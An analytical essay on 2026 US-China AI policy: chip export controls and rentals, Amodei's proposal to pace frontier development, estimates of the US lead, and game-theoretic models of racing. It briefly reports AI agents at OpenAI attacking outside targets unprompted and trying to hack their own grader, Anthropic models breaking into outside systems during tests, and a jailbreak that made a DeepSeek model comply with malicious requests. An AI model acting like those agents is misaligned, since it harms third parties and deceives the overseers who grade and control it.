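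Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, well short of what 1.5 gigawatts implies. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The estimate could still be right, but the public figures show only that smuggling is large.

The Chinese figures come from China's customs service, which apparently recorded these servers entering the country. So Beijing may object mainly to buying American chips on terms that let Washington take a cut, inspect the users and stop the supply, rather than to the chips themselves. If so, its rejection of the H200 is weaker evidence against a race to AGI, because its laboratories were getting better chips anyway.

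Chinese companies could legally rent chips instead. Since November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. The bureau reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the bureau was mapping how Chinese companies did this.

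All this shows that China still depends on Nvidia, as supporters of sales can point out, but that dependence developed under strict controls, without the sales that were supposed to be necessary for it. Smuggled chips also give Washington very little leverage, because it can't cut off a supply it doesn't control. Rented chips are different because their owner can switch them off, and they are probably the best argument for some kind of managed dependence.

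### The rule of November 2026

Washington moved to restrict rentals instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule on November 15, 2026, which took effect four days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

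"Significant" means a combined processing score of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A small Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a model, but a laboratory can't rent the tens of thousands that a frontier model requires. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among buildings. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

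The bureau also required most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to apply for licences, because it thought chips were likely to be diverted from those countries. It made it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, and it formally abolished most of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. Agencies don't usually say this in a press release, and its inclusion suggests that Lutnick's Commerce Department had lost the argument. Rhodium cites reports that the department had earlier paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The order of events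 doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the pause. On November 23 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

The rule still leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues write that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. But they report that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

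The reaction in a Chinese state newspaper was fairly calm. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quoted analysts who accepted that tighter controls could limit access to computing power but thought they might also speed up the move to domestic chips.

### Chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon go further. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lawmakers also wanted to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing denounced the plans as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

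Republicans joined Democrats in criticising Nvidia in November (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*). On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the final defence package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

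The ban on Blackwell sales would narrow the policy of selling older chips but not end it, because officials could still license the H200 case by case.

### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology and then became Anthropic's head of national security, opposed H200 sales six days before Trump approved them. He told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made roughly a hundred times as many of them.

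Chhabra answered the argument about addiction by pointing to the Chinese Communist Party's strategy of "dual circulation", which he said aims to make China independent of foreign supplies and other countries dependent on Chinese ones. He argued that the Party would therefore buy American chips only until China could make its own. In the meantime, the chips would help Chinese companies fill their data centres abroad and win customers there, as he thought had happened with 5G telecoms equipment.

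He predicted Beijing's aim better than Lutnick did. But he also expected China to want a deal in which America supplied its most advanced technology, and Beijing turned out to be reluctant to buy the H200. Chhabra testified that Beijing was "doubling down on AI diffusion" because it was behind at the frontier, which is close to what critics of the race-to-AGI belief say. His testimony doesn't rely on China racing to AGI, but he did assume that very powerful AI would arrive before Trump left office, which makes the next few years of chip sales seem much more important.

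In July 2026 Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He said the lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He also said that nearly all of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week to stop them.

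Anthropic can see who uses its models, so it has good evidence that distillation is happening. Its estimate of the US lead without distillation is much less certain, because nobody can observe how good the Chinese models would otherwise be. If distillation really cuts the US lead by about half, chip controls alone are not enough to protect it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It competes for chips with Chinese laboratories and everyone else. It has given up some revenue by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, and Chhabra presented this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. But he also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would stop Anthropic's American rivals from taking the customers it had turned away. Nvidia's interest in selling is larger and more direct, though neither company's interest is evidence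 of who is right about Beijing.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium estimates how each policy would affect the American lead by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington cancels the H200 licences and strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access.

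| Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Managed access | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls produce the larger lead in every row, but the table leaves out any effect of the policy on China's own production. If Sacks and Huang are completely right that strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly and managed access would keep it slow, the lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. If they are only partly right, strict controls would still produce the larger lead on average. So on Rhodium's numbers, managed access can at best match strict controls in 2030, and China would have more compute in the years before then.

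Compute isn't the only consideration. Managed access would bring in revenue and reduce the risk that Beijing retaliates, perhaps by restricting rare earths again. Americans would also control some of China's compute, so Washington could switch it off in a crisis, which would sharply raise the ratio. Supporters of sales might add that the benefits of dependence take decades to appear and that 2030 is too early to judge it. That is reasonable for someone who thinks AGI is far away, but it won't persuade anyone who expects AGI before then.

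Both scenarios require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals first, since no Chinese company will accept American conditions if it can get the same chips without them. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration fears retaliation. Beijing would then continue to build its own chip industry because it would have no reason to trust American supply, while its laboratories got enough American chips to stay competitive.

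## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

American AI companies had long used competition with China as an argument for going faster. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that they should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which he feared might outrun people's ability to control the results.

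The other reason was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of its AI agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. They had also tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

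He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination raises legal problems.
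3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm that it was. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

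In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

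Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. An American law can't stop laboratories in China, so the China argument is much stronger against this bill than against embedded evaluators.

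### Where China enters the argument

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he thought, China could pull ahead. He expected the Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". If nothing went wrong despite those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

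"Carefully preventing" is generous to the American companies. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at one of them, and he acknowledged similar but less severe ones at others, including his own. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, has better evidence of a difference between American and Chinese laboratories. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results show that criminals could misuse the DeepSeek model more easily, but are weaker evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory is more likely to lose control of a very capable model.

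The May paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and made it hard for Chinese companies to distil American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done none of this and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may still gain more from AI in that scenario by adopting it faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

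Anthropic wanted the larger lead partly for safety. If Chinese models were close behind, companies would feel pressure to release their own with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A lead would provide "breathing room", and the September essay proposed rules to make American laboratories use that time for safety instead of racing one another. In the essay, Anthropic also again asked Washington to tighten controls on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

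None of this requires believing that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. The May paper calls the Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, but it also describes Beijing's AI Plus plan as a push to spread AI through the economy, and it warns that the word "race" gives a "false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic's argument depends more on what Chinese laboratories could do with enough chips and access to American models. But Amodei's phrase about who builds AI "first" implies a finish line, and he doesn't explain why being first would matter so much if the contest never ends.

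### The replies from Trump, Johnson and Bessent

Other company heads were sympathetic. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he called people who wanted one a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In posts on September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026).

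In one of these posts, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that Beijing would put no obstacles in AI's path. Stan (2026) noted in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, since China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023. Trump may have meant that Xi wouldn't slow the development of frontier models, which is more plausible, but an unsourced remark is poor evidence for it.

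House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, citing Reuters). But Amodei had explicitly rejected a halt, so Johnson's objection is a better answer to Sanders and Casar than to Amodei.

The position of Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was harder to classify. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that if it pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei cited Bessent's view with approval. In October Bessent criticised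 alarmism without solutions, but also said that laboratories must own the risks they create (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

By November the White House had moved a little towards Amodei's position. He wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. So although the administration rejected a slowdown, it accepted something close to the first part of the plan.

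The administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, which is harder to reconcile with its fear of losing time to China. Those sales could easily shrink the US lead more than a few weeks of safety testing would.

### Critics outside the government

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win the AI race, owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, as developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks that requiring tests before release and an owner who can recall a model would rule out an American open-weight rival.

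Leavy has a point about open weights. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so strict rules would probably hurt open models most. But Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier models, and companies could still release weaker ones if the rules applied only at the frontier. The argument about superintelligence assumes that whoever builds it first can control it, which Amodei doubts, at least if companies build it quickly.

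Bauschard, who writes about education and AI and draws on competitive debating, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to build and use drones. China might also take the lead one month and lose it the next. Bauschard argues that the important question is whether one side gains a specific ability that its rival can't counter, such as launching undetectable cyberattacks on the rival's weapons.

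This is a fair criticism of a short passage in an essay about something else. The May paper is more specific. Anthropic pointed to Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected partners in April because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. A lead of a few months might therefore matter a great deal in cybersecurity. It is much harder to argue that such a lead would bring lasting military domination, and Bauschard seems right about that.

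He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, but he assumes that the same AI would obey the Party in China. The two fears can be consistent, because Amodei treats them as alternatives: China might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use it. But the more likely China is to lose control, the less the fear of how it would use AI can justify hurrying.

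Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone might preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it has no bearing on how far ahead of China the United States is.

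### How far ahead the United States is

The published estimates of the American lead are all in months. The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, which covers remarks Bessent made in April, puts the lead at three to six months. Also in April, the Brookings fellow Chan told a House committee that China's best models were several months or more behind.

| Source | Date in 2026 | American lead |
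|---|---|---|
| Miami Herald, on Bessent's remarks | April | 3 to 6 months |
| Chan | April | Several months or more |
| Anthropic | May | At least several months |
| Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic | July | 6 to 9 months |

A lead of six months usually means that the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American one was six months ago. Estimates of the lead therefore depend on the tasks and models compared. For example, a comparison of products on general sale in April would have left out Mythos Preview. Two of the four estimates come from Anthropic, which wants tighter controls. But its figures don't differ much from Chan's, and Chan describes China as pursuing applications more than AGI. Laboratories in both countries have released stronger models since July, so the lead may have changed.

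### What a six-month pause would cost

If American companies paused for six months while China continued at its usual speed, they would lose six months of their lead. They would lose less if Chinese laboratories made some of their progress by following American models, because those laboratories would have nothing new to follow during the pause. If half of China's progress came this way, the lead would shrink by only three months.

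| Lead before the pause | If China advances independently | If half its progress depends on following |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |

Slowing down works the same way. A year at half speed costs as much as stopping for six months.

Chinese laboratories clearly follow American ones to some extent. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies distil American closed models, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Chhabra's estimates of the American lead with and without distillation suggest, as a rough guess, that distillation had gained China about six to nine months. If that took two years, during which China roughly kept pace, distillation accounted for between a quarter and three-eighths of its progress. A six-month pause would then shorten the American lead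 by about four months. Chinese companies also learn from published American research, which would reduce the loss, but Chhabra's estimates may overstate the effect of distillation, so the loss could be larger.

Chinese laboratories could go on learning from existing American models for some time after a pause began. The further behind they were, the more they would still have to copy, so a short pause might hardly slow them at first. In Anthropic's scenario, the American lead also reaches 24 months partly because Washington has stopped distillation, which would make China less dependent on American models. A six-month pause in that scenario would therefore probably shorten the lead by close to the full six months, although a country 24 months ahead could easily accept that loss.

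Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work but wanted to slow only by the size of the American lead. If China advances independently, a lead of six to nine months is too short for that. If half of China's progress depends on following the United States, the same lead would last through a pause of 12 to 18 months but would be gone by the end. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, and it is for this lead that the September essay most relies on the May paper. But Anthropic hoped for that lead by 2028, while Amodei feared a disastrous swarm within a year.

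Amodei could reply that the companies don't need to use up the whole lead at once, and that an agreement with China would make these calculations unnecessary. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument in November that America's advantage was large enough for reasonable precautions and that America had other ways of holding China back. Amodei also endorsed the three chip bills before Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with all this but thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, the necessary precautions may take longer than the lead allows.

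### When beliefs about China matter

Whether to slow down also depends on what the rival will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one country, and the rival faces the same choice and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this game, each country would most like both to be careful, but neither wants to be careful alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival races. The average payoff is 4(1 − *p*) for being careful and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which simplifies to 3 − *p*, for racing. Being careful is therefore the better choice if *p* is below one third. At 20%, being careful is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, while at 50% being careful is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but might each settle for a hare.

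If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Racing then has an expected value of 5 − 3*p*, which is always more than 4 − 4*p*, so evidence about the rival can't change the decision.

Trump, Johnson and Leavy argue as if they were in the second game. If the dangers are a hoax and whoever wins AI wins, as Trump says, racing alone is the best possible outcome. Trump's claim about Xi then makes no difference, because the United States should race no matter what Xi announced. The Cairo Review describes this way of thinking as zero-sum, where whoever first gets something like AGI wins.

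Bessent's remarks fit the first game better, but with a much worse payoff for being careful alone. If "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory, that payoff might be −10 instead of 0. The best outcome would still be for both sides to be careful, but care would be worth the risk only to someone who put the chance of China racing below about 8%. A person with these payoffs could sincerely want an agreement with China and still refuse to slow down without one.

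Amodei also seems to assume that mutual care is best, or he wouldn't have proposed global coordination. The lead of 12 to 24 months in his argument is attractive because a country that is far enough ahead can be careful alone without falling behind. If this raises the payoff of being careful alone from 0 to 2.5, care is the better choice for every value of *p*. Beliefs about China would then matter much less, at least until the United States had used up its lead.

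Rendall and colleagues in effect dispute the payoff of 2 for a race, pointing out that no country wins if superintelligence escapes human control. If a race and being left behind are both worth 0, care is better unless the rival is certain to race. Sanders and Casar presumably see the payoffs similarly, since they proposed a ban that would bind only Americans. Bauschard questions the 0 for being left behind, because he doubts that trailing China in AI for a while would be a catastrophe.

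Graylin disputes the probability instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the claim that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did "complete BS". If he is right, *p* could be low enough for care to be the better choice in the first game, but not in the second.

China's diffusion strategy doesn't necessarily mean that *p* is low, because "racing" in these games covers any rival that keeps going while the United States slows down. DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep going because they want customers, even if the state has no plan to reach AGI first. So an American slowdown might not be safe even if Beijing isn't racing to AGI. Showing that it would be safe requires evidence that the Chinese government would restrain its companies, which depends more on its response to American policy than on its current goals.

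### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had been discussing AI since at least the spring. During a summit in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic argued the same day that a large American lead would improve the prospects for such talks. Both may be right, but Beijing would have reason to fear hackers with powerful AI even if it were level with the United States.

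In September, AI topped the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" in the preparatory talks. Trump then hosted Xi on a state visit. In November, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He did not mention any agreement to slow development.

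The hotline may not have been working yet. On October 3, Bessent still described an AI incident warning system as something the United States would propose to China. Such a system could be useful if, say, a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that this was an accident.

Neither government could learn from a hotline whether the other's laboratories had slowed down, which is what a country in the first game would most want to know. Amodei's embedded evaluators might find out, but Beijing would have to let them into Chinese companies, and Washington would presumably have to accept Chinese inspectors in return. Checking from outside would be difficult. American satellites could eventually count Soviet missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder to do with AI.

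## How Beijing reads American AI strategy

While Americans argued in September 2026 about what China would do during a slowdown, Chinese officials and commentators were interpreting that argument. In a brief reply two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. He called for open development that benefits everyone, but did not commit China to speeding up or slowing down.

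Experts quoted by Qi in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on September 16 thought that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who opposed a moratorium shared the aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved, and wanted others to slow down while they themselves continued. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

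In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, argued that fear of China was distracting Washington from AI safety. Unlike Ma and Li, who treated the talk of safety as a cover for competition, Xin thought the dangers were real and that competition was making Americans neglect them. Several American critics of the race story would agree with Xin.

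Xin is an academic, but a state newspaper chose which of his remarks to print. Articles like these, published in English, are good evidence of what the Chinese state press wants foreigners to read, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese scholars conclude in their research or tell officials in private.

### The security minister's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that month in the journal of China's internet regulator. It is better evidence of official thinking because he was writing for a Chinese audience. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article, in which Chen calls AI a new arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers". He urges self-reliance and nationwide mobilisation of resources but, like Xi in 2025, also calls for an "application-oriented approach".

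Chen listed six kinds of risk, Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He put political security first, warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to mass-produce rumours cheaply. The other risks were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI's effect on war. He cited the American models Claude Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China.

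This list doesn't include the United States reaching AGI first. Chen seems to worry more about what Americans, or Chinese dissidents, could do to the Communist Party with AI that already exists. His ministry runs China's secret police and benefits from a sense of threat, much as the US Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet missiles. Other parts of the government may therefore have different worries. The day after his article came out, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which names "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but it is evidence against VandeHei's claim that Beijing isn't very worried about rogue AI.

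### How well containment explains American policy

The containment reading fits much of what Americans have said and done. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, Amodei would slow down only as far as that lead allowed, and Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China. The November rule on renting chips targeted mainly Chinese companies. Chinese readers are right to see the same concern about China on both sides of the American debate.

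But Amodei can want to stay ahead of China without that being the main reason for everything he proposes. For him, China is a reason to slow down *less* than he otherwise would. His proposal to put outside evaluators into American companies would be odd if he mainly wanted to contain China. The Global Times article that quotes Xin also reports some reasons for taking the safety warnings seriously. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company was inventing dangers to hold back its rivals.

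Sanders and Casar's bill, which would bind only American companies, also fits this reading poorly, as do the sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Rendall and colleagues cite the H200 decision as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

A Chinese analyst could fairly answer that Lutnick wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted", so the chip sales were another form of containment. But if selling chips, refusing to sell them, speeding up and slowing down all count as containment, no American policy could be evidence against the theory. Americans make the same mistake when they treat every Chinese plan that omits AGI as concealment.

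Global Times' experts also write as if the United States had one strategy, when its AI companies, president and senators want different things. Xin's version is easier to defend because it describes an effect of American fears and doesn't depend on a hidden plan. In the same week, Trump dismissed the dangers of AI and argued that a slowdown would help China, which is roughly what Xin was complaining about.

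### Self-reliance and the Manus order

Beijing's most expensive response to American policy has been its push for domestic chips, including its resistance to H200 purchases. China has good reason to want its own chips whether or not the containment theory is true, because its companies have lost access to foreign ones several times.

Beijing has also tried to keep Chinese AI companies out of American ownership, most visibly in the case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that made Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company in late December for more than $2 billion.

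Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost at once. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. Even a Chinese state outlet called this a "rare unwinding" (Zhang, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*).

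American policy may have helped cause the dispute. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), a short summary of other outlets' reporting, says moving to Singapore let Manus get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. If so, a rule meant to keep American money out of Chinese AI encouraged a Chinese start-up to leave. Meta then bought it, and Beijing reversed the sale, citing national security. The order shows Beijing considers AI companies worth keeping, but Manus sold a product for office work, and a government that cared only about diffusion might also have blocked the sale.

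### Controls on exporting Chinese AI

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the meetings. The restrictions might have covered both open-weight and closed models. One of the sources said officials had also discussed limiting who could fund AI start-ups and making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

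These meetings came soon after a similar American measure. In June Washington ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models, partly because it feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

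On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Under the draft, China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or the core work of government. It would also restrict exports of some methods of designing AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of anything in the draft.

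The proposal was milder than the summer talks had suggested. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and the controls wouldn't cover technology that companies had already released openly. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that installing a model on a foreign customer's own machines could require permission, but a Chinese company running it abroad on its own cloud would get easier treatment. These exemptions protect sales abroad, which suggests the ministry was trying to balance security against business.

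The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country. It had revised the list several times since 2001, and the draft also covered solar panels and gene therapy, which supports that account. But Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times, connected the list to "certain countries" that restrict Chinese research. Both explanations may be partly right. The proposal is in tension with the minister Chen's article, which had criticised foreign export controls a month earlier.

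### How a false belief could make itself true

The self-fulfilling argument, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and others have made about the American race story, works like this:

1. Americans believe that China is racing to AGI, although it isn't.
2. They act on the belief, for example by banning chip sales and speeding up their own laboratories.
3. Chinese leaders see these acts but not the fear behind them, and conclude that the United States is racing to dominate them.
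4. They start racing so as not to be left behind.
5. Americans see China racing and conclude that they were right from the start.

International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which each country makes itself safer in ways that make the other feel less safe, even if neither wants conflict. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

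A small change in what Chinese planners believe about America can make racing their better choice. In the stag hunt from the slowdown debate, being careful is better as long as the chance that the rival is racing is below one-third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planners put that chance at 20%, and Washington then bans chip sales. They think a ban would be 90% likely if America were racing and 40% likely if it were worried only about weapons. Their estimate that America is racing rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%, which is above the one-third threshold, so racing is now the better choice even if American goals haven't changed.

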